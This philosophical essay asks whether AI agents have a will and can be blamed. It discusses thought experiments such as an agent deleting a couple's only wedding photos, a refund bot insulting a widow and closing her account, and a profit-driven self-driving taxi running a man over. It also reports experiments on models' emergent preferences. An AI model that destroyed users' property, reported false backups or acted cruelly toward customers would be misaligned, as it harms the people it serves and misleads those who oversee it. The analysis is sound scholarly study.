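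Frankish argues that we can't explain people's talk just by supposing that they too are playing the chat game. Their words are connected to everything else they do, and we have to attribute many more desires to them to explain it all. But he was writing about systems that only produce text. The photographer's agent writes that it will free some space, looks for large folders, deletes one, checks how much space is left and reports the result. Its words and actions fit together, and the obvious explanation is that it was trying to free space.

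*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar case for the language agents that Park and colleagues described in 2023. One agent had a long series of conversations in a day, through which a Valentine's Day party gradually took shape. Little would connect these conversations without the goal of holding the party. A defender of a deep theory will also want to look inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

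According to interpretationism, a system needs little to count as having beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have them, and that having them in this sense doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Frankish repeats Dennett's warning against attributing more to a system than we need to predict its behavior. On Dennett's view, a thermostat may believe that something is too something, but it has no beliefs about rooms or temperatures.

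To explain what the photographer's agent did, we likewise need to attribute to it only a goal of freeing space and a belief that the folder was large, not contempt for the couple. If its notes recorded that these were the only copies, we would have to credit it with knowing that too, and the deletion would look much worse. An interpretationist can therefore say that the agent acted for a reason. Whether ignoring their pictures shows disregard for the couple depends on whether such a goal amounts to a will, and so on what a will is.

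### Keshet's case against responsible machines

Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, denies that such systems are agents in any sense that matters for responsibility. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does and answer for it.
2. Committing oneself requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
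3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. Therefore, such systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the claim about commitment by contrasting deliberate deception with harm caused during an epileptic seizure. Carelessness falls between the two. The man who forgot to collect his partner from hospital never committed himself to leaving her there. Keshet could say that he had committed himself to her and failed to honour that commitment, which a system without commitments could not do. With that addition, the claim is close to McKenna's view of people who fail to show due regard.

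The demand for intrinsic intentionality is more doubtful. Keshet says that a physical system could have it, so he doesn't rule out machines in principle, but he gives no test for when a state has meaning "for" the system in that state. He replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs is useful for prediction but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. For Dennett, though, having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. Dennett's reason, as Frankish reports it, is that we can't draw a non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and those we merely find it convenient to describe that way. Keshet's reply assumes there is such a line.

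The same thing happens when he takes up functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. He first replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough, but functionalism is about what happens between them. He then adds that the internal organisation isn't enough either unless the states have intrinsic significance, which is the point a functionalist would dispute.

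The conclusion follows from the other premises without the claim about free will. Keshet says that freedom in his sense doesn't require indeterminism, so neither he nor an opponent needs to solve the problem of free will.

Most of Keshet's argument rests on his description of the models. He writes that training teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, that the objective doesn't encode truth, and that sampling plays no part in training. This is accurate for the first phase of training, but the feedback phase uses whole answers sampled from the model, and some of its rewards depend on correctness. So the model does learn from the results of its own outputs. This doesn't show that it understands them, but Keshet can't rely on the claim that it never had a chance to correct itself.

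He also argues that a model trained on text knows tokens only through other tokens, and that models with vision still rely mostly on text. An AI agent has a little more contact with the world. If it tries to open a folder that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and can try another. This contact is limited, and even a thermostat has some. But if the agent writes in its notes that the pictures are backed up when they aren't, its next step goes wrong even if no person ever reads the notes. That looks more like being mistaken than a thermometer's false reading does.

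Keshet's argument about self-attribution relies on a lack of evidence that models regard their outputs as their own. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, lists some relevant findings. Models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe the tendency when asked, and models can partly recognise text they wrote earlier. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether this changed the model's reports about itself. The model showed some awareness of its states, but very unreliably. These results make it harder to say that nothing in a model refers to the model itself. They don't establish ownership, though, since a person can report that she snores without taking responsibility for it.

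Keshet rejects the suggestion that a system chooses because the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Randomness in sampling makes an output harder to predict, he says, but doesn't make anyone its author. He is surely right, since someone who picked her words by rolling dice would not be freer than the rest of us. But this shows only that the random draw doesn't supply a choice. If the program always took the most probable token, nothing would be random, and we could still ask whether the system had chosen, because any preference it has lies in the probabilities.

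This helps with the refund agent that had polite instructions and correct records, and insulted a customer because the program drew an unlikely token. Suppose the program draws a rude word for one customer in a hundred, and the agent then closes the customer's account nine times in ten, compared with once in a thousand after a polite word. Which customers get the rude word is a matter of chance, but the weights explain why the agent usually closes their accounts afterwards. A clerk whose tongue slips will normally apologise, and we could say that an agent that drew the rude word and then apologised had slipped as well. It is much harder to say this of an agent that went on to close the account.

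Keshet would answer that the agent chose neither the word nor what followed. He says the same of models that write out intermediate steps, because the steps come from the same process of producing tokens. But as Frankish observes, neural mechanisms produce our own utterances, and nobody infers from this that people never deliberate. Keshet's argument would be stronger if the steps made no difference to what the model did.

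In another of his examples, a model asserts that people ought to keep promises, elsewhere justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. That would count against its having commitments. But this is a claim about how models behave, and experiments might not confirm it for every model. If such experiments matter, the transformer design alone can't settle whether a model has commitments.

### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

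Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Löhr thinks this leaves something out when machines talk. If I promise to mow your lawn, I owe it to you in particular, so you can complain in a way a passer-by can't. If I tell you the bank is open on Sunday and it's shut, I owe you an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot makes the promise or the false statement, we look for someone who owes us these things. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing them, and often no human made the promise. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

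Several philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy for the people behind it. Philip Nickel finds it "absurd" to hold a computer to its promises, and Green and Michel think that its engineers are ultimately responsible. Löhr accepts this for simple assistants. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology.

Löhr thinks it fails for an imagined successor that goes on adapting to its owner. In his example, you ask the device to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning, as the manual warned. Löhr concludes that neither the company nor its engineers are responsible, since they couldn't control or predict the mistake.

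This argument isn't very convincing. A restaurant can't dismiss a complaint by saying the waiter is still learning, because it chose to have him serve customers. And in many current systems the weights stay fixed during use, so the developer has had a chance to test much of what customers encounter, apart from saved notes and instructions.

The sentence to the man facing eviction is a better test of Löhr's view. A shop can adopt a chatbot's promise of a refund as its own, because it can pay the money. But if the company speaks through the chatbot, it would be reporting its own indifference when the chatbot says "I don't care what happens to you", though perhaps nobody there ever felt any. The company can apologise for letting the man read the sentence, but it can't very well take it back as something it had meant.

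Löhr thinks we therefore face a dilemma. Either chatbots don't speak at all, and we have no language for what they do, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers to widen it. But people already report what a timetable says and complain to the railway when it is wrong, so we have some language for what chatbots do even if they don't speak. Frankish's chat game offers another description, and Löhr himself mentions Williams and Bayne's notion of "proto-assertions". Widening the notion of responsibility could also mean only that users may challenge a chatbot's statements and expect a correction. That would be a sensible rule for conversations, but it would not show that the man has reason to resent the chatbot.

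### What fluency adds

Löhr's dilemma assumes that speaking and being responsible go together. Russell similarly suggests that responsible agents need language to put norms into words and tell one reaction from another. A language model appears to do much of this. Given the widow's letter, it could probably say which of the shop's sentences was insulting and why she was more hurt than annoyed. If Russell is right and the fluency is real, the model has something that responsible agents need and that small children mostly lack.

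Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, doubts that AI systems' fluency is real. He holds that using language means following rules, not just behaving as if one did, and that one can learn to follow a rule only if others can hold one to it with praise, blame and sanctions. Present systems can't appreciate these responses, so on his view they aren't yet language users. The feedback phase of training corrects a model's outputs, but Sambrotta wants the correction to communicate that something was wrong. Watson similarly distinguished a moral demand from a scolding that merely changes behavior.

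If Russell and Sambrotta are both right, responsibility requires language and language requires responsibility. McKenna could accept this kind of circle, since he already thinks that being responsible and holding people responsible depend on each other. But then a system's fluency can't be independent evidence that it is responsible, because we would have to know whether we can hold it responsible before we could call it fluent in the full sense.

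Fenoglio goes further and denies that evidence about a system's abilities could settle the matter. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he treats making a commitment as occupying a position in a practice where people assess and sanction one another. Humans hold all these positions in conversations with language models, and a more capable model would not change that. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

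This explains why the man might feel foolish demanding an apology, but it makes a speaker's standing depend too heavily on other people. If a village refused to take a foreigner's promises seriously, she would still have made them. Fenoglio could say that the foreigner has standing among her own people, whereas a language model has none anywhere. Even so, the village is wrong to ignore her, and a large part of the reason seems to be a fact about her, that she can understand and keep a promise.

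If the refund agent can explain, when asked, why a widow would find its email cruel, its makers can't easily excuse it by saying it had no information about how such words affect people. But fluency alone doesn't make it a fit target of blame. Robert Harris spoke fluent English, and Watson still asked whether Harris could understand what people were blaming him for.

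## Accounts of will that a machine might satisfy

Suppose a photographer's human assistant deleted a couple's wedding pictures to free up space, knowing there were no other copies. The couple would probably say she didn't care. They might mean that she had no wish for them to keep their pictures, that the loss wouldn't have upset her, or that she didn't think their loss was a reason to leave the folder alone. All of these are usually true of a callous person, so we seldom need to say which we mean. But an AI agent might have something like wishes without being able to get upset, or it might write sensible opinions about other people's property without wanting anything. In such cases, whether its conduct shows a bad will depends on what a will is.

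### Wanting, feeling and judging

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), explain good will in terms of intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. A person has good will if she wants the right things and thinks of them in the right way. They discuss Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes Jim is somebody's property. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that, on this account, Huck deserves praise if he acts from a desire for everybody to get respect. He would not deserve praise if he just wanted never to hand over a friend, since he would then also protect a friend who was planning something dreadful.

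David Shoemaker thinks caring about something means being disposed to feel certain emotions about it. A man who cares about his allotment worries during a frost and is glad when the beans come up. T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think a person's will consists of her judgements about what counts as a reason. On their view, the assistant shows disregard because she judged that the couple's loss didn't count against deleting the folder.

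Huck is a harder case for Scanlon, Smith and Talbert, because he seems to judge that he is doing wrong. They could say that he also judges that Jim matters, even if he couldn't put this into words. A language model raises the opposite difficulty, because it can put almost any judgement into words but may not have made it.

Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, takes a broader view that includes the agent's motivations, what she believed about her act, and what she ought to have believed about it. He also argues that people are responsible only for the quality of their will, not for the consequences of their acts. So the assistant would be equally to blame if the photographer found a forgotten backup in a drawer. This matters for AI systems because a disastrous loss may come from an innocent mistake, and real indifference may do no damage.

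On the desire account, a machine needs states that steer it towards some end for that end's own sake. On Shoemaker's, it needs to be disposed to something like worry and gladness. If emotions require feelings, whether a machine can meet Shoemaker's condition depends on the disputed question of machine consciousness. If they are mainly patterns of attention and response, a machine might have them without any feelings.

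On the judgement account, the machine has to take facts as reasons for or against doing something. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that an AI system could have free will if it acts intentionally, chooses between alternatives and controls the resulting actions, but that it would also need a capacity for moral cognition to bear moral responsibility. A self-driving car might steer towards an end without that capacity. Language models often write moral judgements, but if an AI agent writes that wedding pictures are irreplaceable and deletes them in its next step, we have reason to doubt that it judged them irreplaceable, as we would with a person.

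### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues base their case for blameworthy AI on the desire account, because they don't want to assume that AI systems have emotions or make judgements about right and wrong. They add that if some systems turn out to do either, the rival accounts would also imply that those systems can be blameworthy.

They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a man whose main aim at work is profit, has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that it usually pays to obey the traffic rules unless nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is about. Travis realises that running the man over is the most efficient thing to do, and does it. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal that has learned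 the same lessons. It detects a man in the same circumstances, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

Travis is plainly ruthless, and what makes him so is that he doesn't care about the man. Tesber doesn't seem to care either. Someone might object that "not caring" is only a figure of speech when we apply it to a car. To meet this objection, Altehenger and colleagues translate caring into desiring and adopt a condition from Arpaly and Schroeder. Slightly simplified, it holds that an agent is blameworthy for its behaviour if either of these facts explains the behaviour, by making sense of it in the light of what the agent wants:

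- The agent has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad.
- The agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

Acting from a desire for something bad shows ill will. A combat drone would show ill will if its only desire in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets. Lacking a desire for something good shows a lack of good will, which is the charge against Travis and Tesber. In both cases, the agent has to desire, or fail to desire, the thing under the right description, as in the discussion of Huck.

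The good thing desired can be everything morality requires or only part of it. If utilitarianism were true, for instance, a desire for the whole would be a desire to maximise happiness. A desire to avoid killing people is a desire for a part. Tesber wants only profit, so it has neither desire. The argument also has to show that Tesber has desires at all, and that the missing desire explains what it did.

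### Whether a taxi can want anything

Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of desire. They leave out Dennett's because they think many AI systems obviously have desires on his view.

On the standard functionalist theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, so it seems to qualify. A critic could say, for example, that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs because they play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this would rule out infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia, who obviously want things. They think any theory broad enough to include infants and a wide range of animals will include Tesber too.

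On the teleofunctionalist theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. Evolution and learning give animals' states their functions. AI systems didn't evolve, but most defenders of the theory allow that a designer's intentions can also give a state its function. Otherwise they would have to say that an android had no desires even if it behaved and processed information as a human being does.

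Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory, on which desires belong to a learning system. Altehenger and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. His brain registers the smile and releases a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing her step and responding with his own. On the reward theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way. Tesber would want profit if representing a profit triggered a similar signal in its software. Some programs learn to play computer games in a similar way.

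The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* notes that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the workings of the reward system, which the dopamine system implements in human beings and many other animals. A summary of the book also calls intrinsic desires "states of the brain". If this biological basis is part of the definition, Tesber can't have intrinsic desires. But if the dopamine system is only how animals implement a certain kind of learning, a computer might implement it differently. Altehenger and colleagues' argument depends on this second reading.

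The phenomenological theory is the least favourable to Tesber, because it identifies wanting something with being disposed to feel pleasure when you come to believe that you have it. Altehenger and colleagues say that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that Tesber has them. This is true, but much weaker than what they say about the other theories. If someone accepts the phenomenological theory and doubts that cars feel anything, their point gives that person no reason to think that Tesber wants a profit.

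### Whether a thermostat would be blameworthy too

Like Tesber, a thermostat has no desire to avoid killing people. If lacking that desire were enough for a lack of good will, we would have to blame not only Tesber but also a thermostat that keeps heating a flat where an old man is dying of heatstroke.

Altehenger and colleagues avoid this by limiting when an absence explains something, using an example from Arpaly and Schroeder. If aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, the crops would not have failed, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the aliens' absence. A lack of rain does explain it, because rain could easily have come. So an absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing makes a difference in a nearby possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could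 have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

They use the same point to exempt toddlers and dogs. A toddler's biology prevents him from acquiring such a sophisticated desire in any nearby world. The thermostat is exempt for a similar reason, since a device that could want to protect people would hardly count as a thermostat. It also doesn't choose between ways of reaching its goal, so it is a poor candidate for desires on the functionalist theory.

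Machines between the thermostat and the taxi are harder cases. Suppose a robot lawnmower that plans its own route and learns from its mistakes kills a hedgehog. The manufacturer could easily have given it the aim of avoiding animals. On this argument, the mower seems to have shown a lack of good will. But most of us would call the mower badly designed, and perhaps call the manufacturer callous.

The test also makes an agent's will depend on how easily somebody could have changed it. Two taxis might run over two men for the same reasons, though only one has software that its makers could have modified. It would be strange to call only that one ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues point out that many theorists think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a man's psychopathy rules out concern for others as firmly as a toddler's age does, the missing desire wouldn't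 explain what he does. They could say that he might easily have been born without the condition, but then they would need to explain why a toddler might not easily have been a few years older.

A better reason for not blaming the thermostat may be that it never registers the old man at all. Arpaly's earlier book, *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage*, defines good and ill will by how a person responds to moral reasons, whether or not she recognizes them as moral. The thermostat couldn't have responded to such a reason, so it isn't disregarding one. Being indifferent to someone seems to involve taking account of him and giving his interests no weight, as Travis does.

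Tesber's case then depends on what "a man" means in its software. If "a man" is only a category of soft obstacle that does little damage to the bumper, Tesber resembles the lawnmower. If Tesber represents that the man is alive and will die, the comparison with Travis is much stronger. The story doesn't settle this, and readers can easily fill in the missing details from what they know about Travis.

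### From one goal to many tendencies

Tesber's wants are clear because the philosophers who invented it stipulated them. A language model has many trained tendencies, but nobody has a list of its intrinsic desires. It may tend to console bereaved people, follow a shop's instructions, refuse to help with poisons and match the tone of the text so far.

The functionalist theory first requires finding out which of a machine's apparent desires are intrinsic. If one line in the shop's instructions can make Robin, the refund assistant, sneer at widows instead of consoling them, then neither the kindness nor the scorn seems to reflect an intrinsic desire. Both would depend on a more basic disposition to play whatever character the instructions describe. This is close to Frankish's view that a language model wants only to play the chat game. A refusal that persists under every sort of instruction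 would be a better candidate for an intrinsic desire, and experimenters can test for such refusals.

A different problem for the teleofunctionalist theory is that training may not determine which function a model's state has. Training rewarded answers that raters scored highly, and these were often kind. The resulting state might therefore have the function of producing kindness or of producing what raters like. These functions would lead to different answers if a rater preferred flattery to kindness.

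The reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder accept, fits language models least well. Ella's smile sets off a signal inside Louis, and he keeps learning from such signals throughout his life. A language model's scores in training typically come from a separate program, and its weights stay fixed while it answers the widow. So it is doubtful that the model ever had a reward system of its own, and once deployed it may have no learning signal at all. On a strict reading of the theory, Robin would then have had no desires when it wrote the email. One could reply that training left the model with desires, much as a person might keep wanting smiles after an injury stopped him learning. But this reply gives up the claim that a desire consists in having a working reward system.

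It is also harder to show that something is missing, because one act is not enough to establish what an agent tends to do. Suppose the photographer's AI agent almost always asks before it deletes irreplaceable files, but this time the note saying that these were the only copies was buried in a long log. The agent seems to have the right tendency, but something prevented that tendency from operating. This is more like the man who forgot to collect his partner from hospital than like Travis. If the agent instead deletes such files whenever it needs space, and accurately records the loss in its notes, the comparison with Travis is reasonable.

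Addiction raises a further problem for the desire account. According to the reviewer, Arpaly and Schroeder accept that addictive drugs stimulate the reward system artificially, so the desire can keep growing without matching satisfaction. We condemn a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but probably not as harshly as one who does it to watch football. If a bad will depended only on how strong one's desires are, the addict should seem at least as bad. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit drives much of what an addict does, and that cravings make the desire seem stronger than it is. The reviewer isn't convinced, and suspects that we make allowances because the addict struggles for self-control, which may involve something besides desire.

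Training can produce a similar excess. A company might reward its agent so heavily for closing cases quickly that the agent closes the widow's account to get rid of her complaint. If we excuse addicts because they struggle, calling this a malfunction of its training won't excuse the agent unless something in it resists the tendency. Without that resistance, the same excess of reward that would partly excuse a person would be the whole explanation of the agent's bad will.

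### How much Altehenger and colleagues claim

Altehenger and colleagues defend AI blameworthiness only in the attributability sense. It may be fitting to call Tesber ruthless even if Tesber doesn't deserve punishment, and its designers and users may be blameworthy too. They reasonably cite this limit in reply to people who find the conclusion absurd. If it still seems absurd, they say, either the desire account or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would also be worth knowing.

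Altehenger and colleagues' conclusion is still stronger than the claim that Tesber's driving was wrong, because they want to be able to criticise the system itself. Keshet, by contrast, accepts that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards but denies that the model is responsible for them. We might agree with him that the email to the widow was cruel without thinking that Robin is cruel.

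Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values, much as manipulators might implant attitudes in a person. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this may show that blaming a robot harshly would be unfair, but not that the robot isn't ruthless. Travis would still be ruthless if a terrible childhood or tampering by evil neuroscientists had made him so. This seems right about the word "ruthless", but even people who think the manipulated man deserves no resentment can agree that he is ruthless, which shows how little attributability requires.

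The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms have no quality of will because they can't feel anything. Altehenger and colleagues reject the requirement of sentience but don't reply to her in detail, hoping instead that their arguments about desire will cast doubt on it. Those arguments aren't enough by themselves, because someone who agrees with Véliz will also reject the theories on which Tesber can have desires without feelings.

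### What blaming a machine could achieve

McKenna holds that blame's primary function is to engage the wrongdoer in a moral conversation. Altehenger and colleagues grant that if he is right, and if AI systems can't take part in such a conversation, then blaming them can't serve that function. But they doubt that blame has a single primary function. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) consider several things that blame does for people and ask which of them it would still do if the target were a machine.

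They don't think blame could make a machine suffer as it deserves, because it is hard to see how blame would harm it, and they doubt that such suffering is good anyway. Blame could change a machine's behaviour if the machine learned from complaints or if engineers altered it after reading them. They think a machine might even learn more reliably than a person, because it wouldn't sulk or try to blame someone else.

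They were more doubtful about conversation, noting that systems like ChatGPT couldn't explain how they reached their decisions and might not be able to ask for forgiveness. Yet people discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, and these discussions help the living understand moral reasons. Similarly, pedestrians can discuss a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety, even if the car can't join in.

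McKenna could accept that such discussions are valuable and still deny that they show the car is a fit target of blame. He explains blaming the dead in terms of what we would say to them if they were here. The slaveholder could have understood an accusation, but Tesber couldn't understand one even if we made it in person.

Protest and signalling don't require the target to understand them. Someone who objects to the car's priorities can stand up for pedestrians' safety, show bystanders what she values and reassure people who were nearly hit. Altehenger and Menges describe a robot waiter that serves white customers first. An onlooker who objects aloud shows solidarity with the customers who have to wait, even if the robot doesn't understand her.

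The last function comes from Scanlon, who sees blame as a way of revising a relationship after someone has damaged it. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If a butler stopped taking care over the staff plan, his employer might give the job to somebody else. If an AI system had the job and began to put bargain hunting before the plan, its users might stop relying on it and replace it. But people also replace a broken dishwasher. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the AI system made a decision and the dishwasher didn't, so their example depends on the claim that the system's priorities are attitudes and not just settings.

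Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that none of these functions shows that a machine is blameworthy. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. They think this might hold even for a system that isn't blameworthy, since the usual objection to blaming the innocent is that it harms them unfairly. Altehenger and colleagues add that blame can be justified overall and still be unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny. Someone who shouts at a blameless machine to comfort its victim may be doing the right thing, but she is mistaken if she thinks the machine deserves it.

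Blaming the machine might also distract people from the company that made it. Altehenger and Menges accept this worry and say that we should sometimes blame only the company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) offers some evidence that the worry is realistic, from an experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but they didn't judge the company, programmers or users more harshly. This doesn't show that blaming the AI made them more lenient towards the people involved. In other research, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused and expected developers to pay more, so people who blame a machine may still hold its makers liable.

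### Unequal concern in a decision rule

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, look for regard in much simpler systems, such as programs that decide who gets a loan. They start from Strawson's account of resentment and argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups, relative to each other, not on how the outcomes differ. This concern appears in the decision-maker's utility function, which represents how good or bad it considers each outcome.

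A refund program, for example, must decide whether to pay a claim that may be fraudulent. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *a* the loss the program assigns to refusing an honest customer, and *b* the loss it assigns to paying a fraudster. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*a* from refusing and *pb* from paying, so the program should refuse when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it treats refusing an honest customer as four times as bad as paying a fraudster, it refuses only when *p* is above 0.8, and if it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, it refuses when *p* is above 0.5.

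Suppose the program uses the higher threshold for customers in one part of town and the lower one for customers in another. Two people, one from each area, file equally suspicious claims, each with a 0.6 probability of fraud, and only the second is refused. She would resent that the program counts a wrongful refusal as less serious when it happens to her. If the threshold were the same for everybody, one district might still get more refusals because more of its claims looked suspicious. On Babic and Johnson King's view, this difference alone would not show unequal concern.

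Comparing thresholds can miss some kinds of disregard, however. A shop might use the same threshold everywhere but never check whether its fraud estimates were accurate for the poorer district. Customers there would have good reason to feel that somebody didn't care about them. The comparison would also miss a program that cared equally little about everyone.

According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King deny that these programs make judgements in the usual sense, and think Arpaly and Schroeder's account doesn't apply to them. But Babic and Johnson King hold that programs can have tendencies to treat some things as having evaluative significance, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. So they defend a stronger response than Altehenger and colleagues do, for systems that are much less like agents than Tesber.

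It is easier to agree that the resentment is appropriate than that it should be directed at the program. If the shop's owner typed in the two thresholds, they show the owner's attitude. The case for attributing the attitude to the program is stronger if the program learned the thresholds from old decisions and nobody at the shop wanted them, although the shop could still be at fault for not checking them.

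### How close these accounts come to McKenna's regard

Like the desire account, McKenna's notion of regard leaves room for caring about a person's suffering itself, as Jenny did. Huck's good will is of this kind, since he cares about Jim despite having the wrong opinions about slavery.

But for McKenna, an agent's quality of will also depends on whether it appreciates the regard that other people expect. Tesber can lack a desire not to kill without understanding that anyone expects anything of it. Its designers could add a desire for approval, so that it avoided whatever made people complain, but it would still not understand why they complained. On McKenna's theory, its running the man over would therefore not be a moral contribution. He might at most allow that the conduct is attributable to Tesber, as he now does in Finn's case.

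Shoemaker's account fits McKenna's examples better. The two nurses who broke their promise, for instance, differ largely in their feelings. Yet McKenna's condition concerns what an agent can appreciate and how she can adjust her conduct. A cold but scrupulous person could meet it by understanding how others would interpret her acts and taking care not to wrong them. A machine without emotions would fail on Shoemaker's account but might meet McKenna's condition, unless appreciating what a slight means to its victim requires feeling something.

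The judgement account comes closest to McKenna's in the kind of thinking it requires. To judge that the widow's grief is no reason to be gentle, an agent has to consider her grief as a possible reason. McKenna also requires the agent to be able to see that she has a claim on it, which Scanlon and Talbert don't require, as the case of Robert Harris showed. *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* suggests a similar distinction between two kinds of blame. People who grew up without any glimpse of true morality are open only to detached blame, while people who share our basic moral outlook are open to ordinary blame, even if they are ignorant about some particular wrong.

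Tesber clearly belongs with the outsiders, if it belongs anywhere in this scheme. A language model is harder to place because it could probably tell the widow what regard the shop owed her, while Tesber could never tell the man in the lane what regard he was owed.

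## What experiments show about values behind model outputs

When a waiter spills soup on a customer, the other diners can't tell from the spill alone whether he was clumsy or spiteful. They would learn more from knowing whether he often spills soup, whether he is also rude to that customer outside the restaurant, and whether he would have spilled it on someone he liked. Similarly, if an AI system's conduct expresses a will, something behind the conduct has to be fairly stable, show up in different situations, and help to cause what the system does. Researchers can check this more easily with a language model than with a waiter, because they can give a model the same prompt a thousand times and then change one word.

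On the role-play view, a value that seems to be the system's own may still come from the model portraying a character who has that value. If Robin is steadily scornful, the widow may not care about the difference, since her complaint is about Robin. But if the scorn disappears as soon as the prompt suggests a different part, it is weak evidence that the system has a bad will. So the most useful experiments change the part the model is prompted to play and check which values remain.

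### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using short descriptions drawn from a set of 500. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot", and another was that AIs gain the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the order swapped.

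They then tried to sum up each model's choices with a utility for every outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. In their version, the utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 times in 100.

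Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger the model, the better a set of utilities fitted its choices. No set of utilities would predict random choices. The largest models also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a kettle and a kettle to a parrot. These cycles appeared in under 1% of the triples sampled, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

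Some of the preferences were alarming. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

But a good portrayal would also be consistent. A novelist could answer the whole questionnaire as a miser without contradicting herself, and someone who could read her brain would probably find the miser's ranking in it. To find out whether the ranking is hers, we would have to ask her the same questions while she was writing a different character.

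In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for a typical pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did this for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

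The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence for a stable will than it looks, because almost any character would rather prevent a nuclear war than gain a hundred dollars. A preference peculiar to one model that survived in every setting would be stronger evidence. The relative values GPT-4o placed on lives might have been an example, but Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings of human lives were among the least stable. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only the models' guesses about what the user wanted. One way to find out would be to keep the school essay and vary only what the prompt says about the teacher's opinions.

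*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses another test for inconsistency. Someone who prefers a small cottage to a boat should normally also prefer a larger cottage to the boat. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each slightly more attractive than the one before, and compared every step with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder's statement at least as often at each higher step.

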